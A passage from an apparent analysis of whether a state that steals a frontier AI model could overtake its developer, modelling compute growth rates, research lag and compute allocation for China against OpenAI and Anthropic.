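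A state could keep adding chips. The stock in China should grow 1.6-fold during 2026, from 1.9 million H100-equivalents to about 3 million. The table shows what happens at this and other growth rates for a thief that starts with 1.5 times its victim's research compute and a lag of three months. It assumes an exponent of 0.5 and measures the lag in months of research at the victim's starting pace.

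| Growth of the thief's research compute | Victim grows threefold a year | Victim grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Recovers 0.5 months, then falls back | Recovers 0.4 months, then falls back |
| 1.6-fold a year | Recovers 0.9 months, then falls back | Recovers 0.6 months, then falls back |
| 2.5-fold a year | Overtakes after 14 months | Recovers 1.4 months, then falls back |
| Same as the victim | Overtakes after 10 months | Overtakes after 10 months |

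The thief could overtake only if its research compute grew about 2.4-fold a year against OpenAI's growth rate, or 3.1-fold against Anthropic's. At those minimum rates, overtaking would take more than a year and a half. China's actual growth is well below both. Letting in the Nvidia chips stored in Hong Kong, or moving more existing chips into research, would give the thief more research compute at the start but would not raise its growth rate for long.

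Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because prices change, and the victim's research share may change too. Epoch AI also tracks OpenAI's data centre capacity in gigawatts, which tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of the year, growth will have slowed to 2.5-fold a year. A thief growing 1.6-fold a year would then keep its advantage in research compute for 11 months, but it would make up only 1.4 months of its lag in that time. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's compute would grow faster than its capacity in gigawatts.

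The starting advantage of 1.5 is generous to the thief. On the figures expected for the end of 2026, a thief using all of China's compute would have less than half of OpenAI's research compute. With square-root returns, it would work about two thirds as fast as OpenAI. Even if neither side added chips, a three-month lag would grow to about seven months within a year.

### What the allocation gap adds

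Stealing the model lets the thief match the developer's gain from using it, and favouring research can then make the thief faster than the developer. If the model doubles the speed of research, it does so for both sides after the theft, so their relative speed depends on how much compute each puts into research. With square-root returns, China at the end of 2025 would have done research about 54% as fast as OpenAI without the model's speedup, and 109% as fast with it.

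The allocation gap accounts for a much smaller part of that improvement. If the thief had given research only half its compute, as OpenAI did, it would have worked 5% more slowly than OpenAI. Raising the share to 65% made it 9% faster. The theft removes most of the thief's disadvantage, and the gap puts the thief ahead only because the two totals are close.

By the end of 2026, the thief and OpenAI no longer have similar amounts of total compute. The same increase in the share of compute the thief uses for research, from 50% to 65%, would raise its speed from 60% of OpenAI's to 68%.
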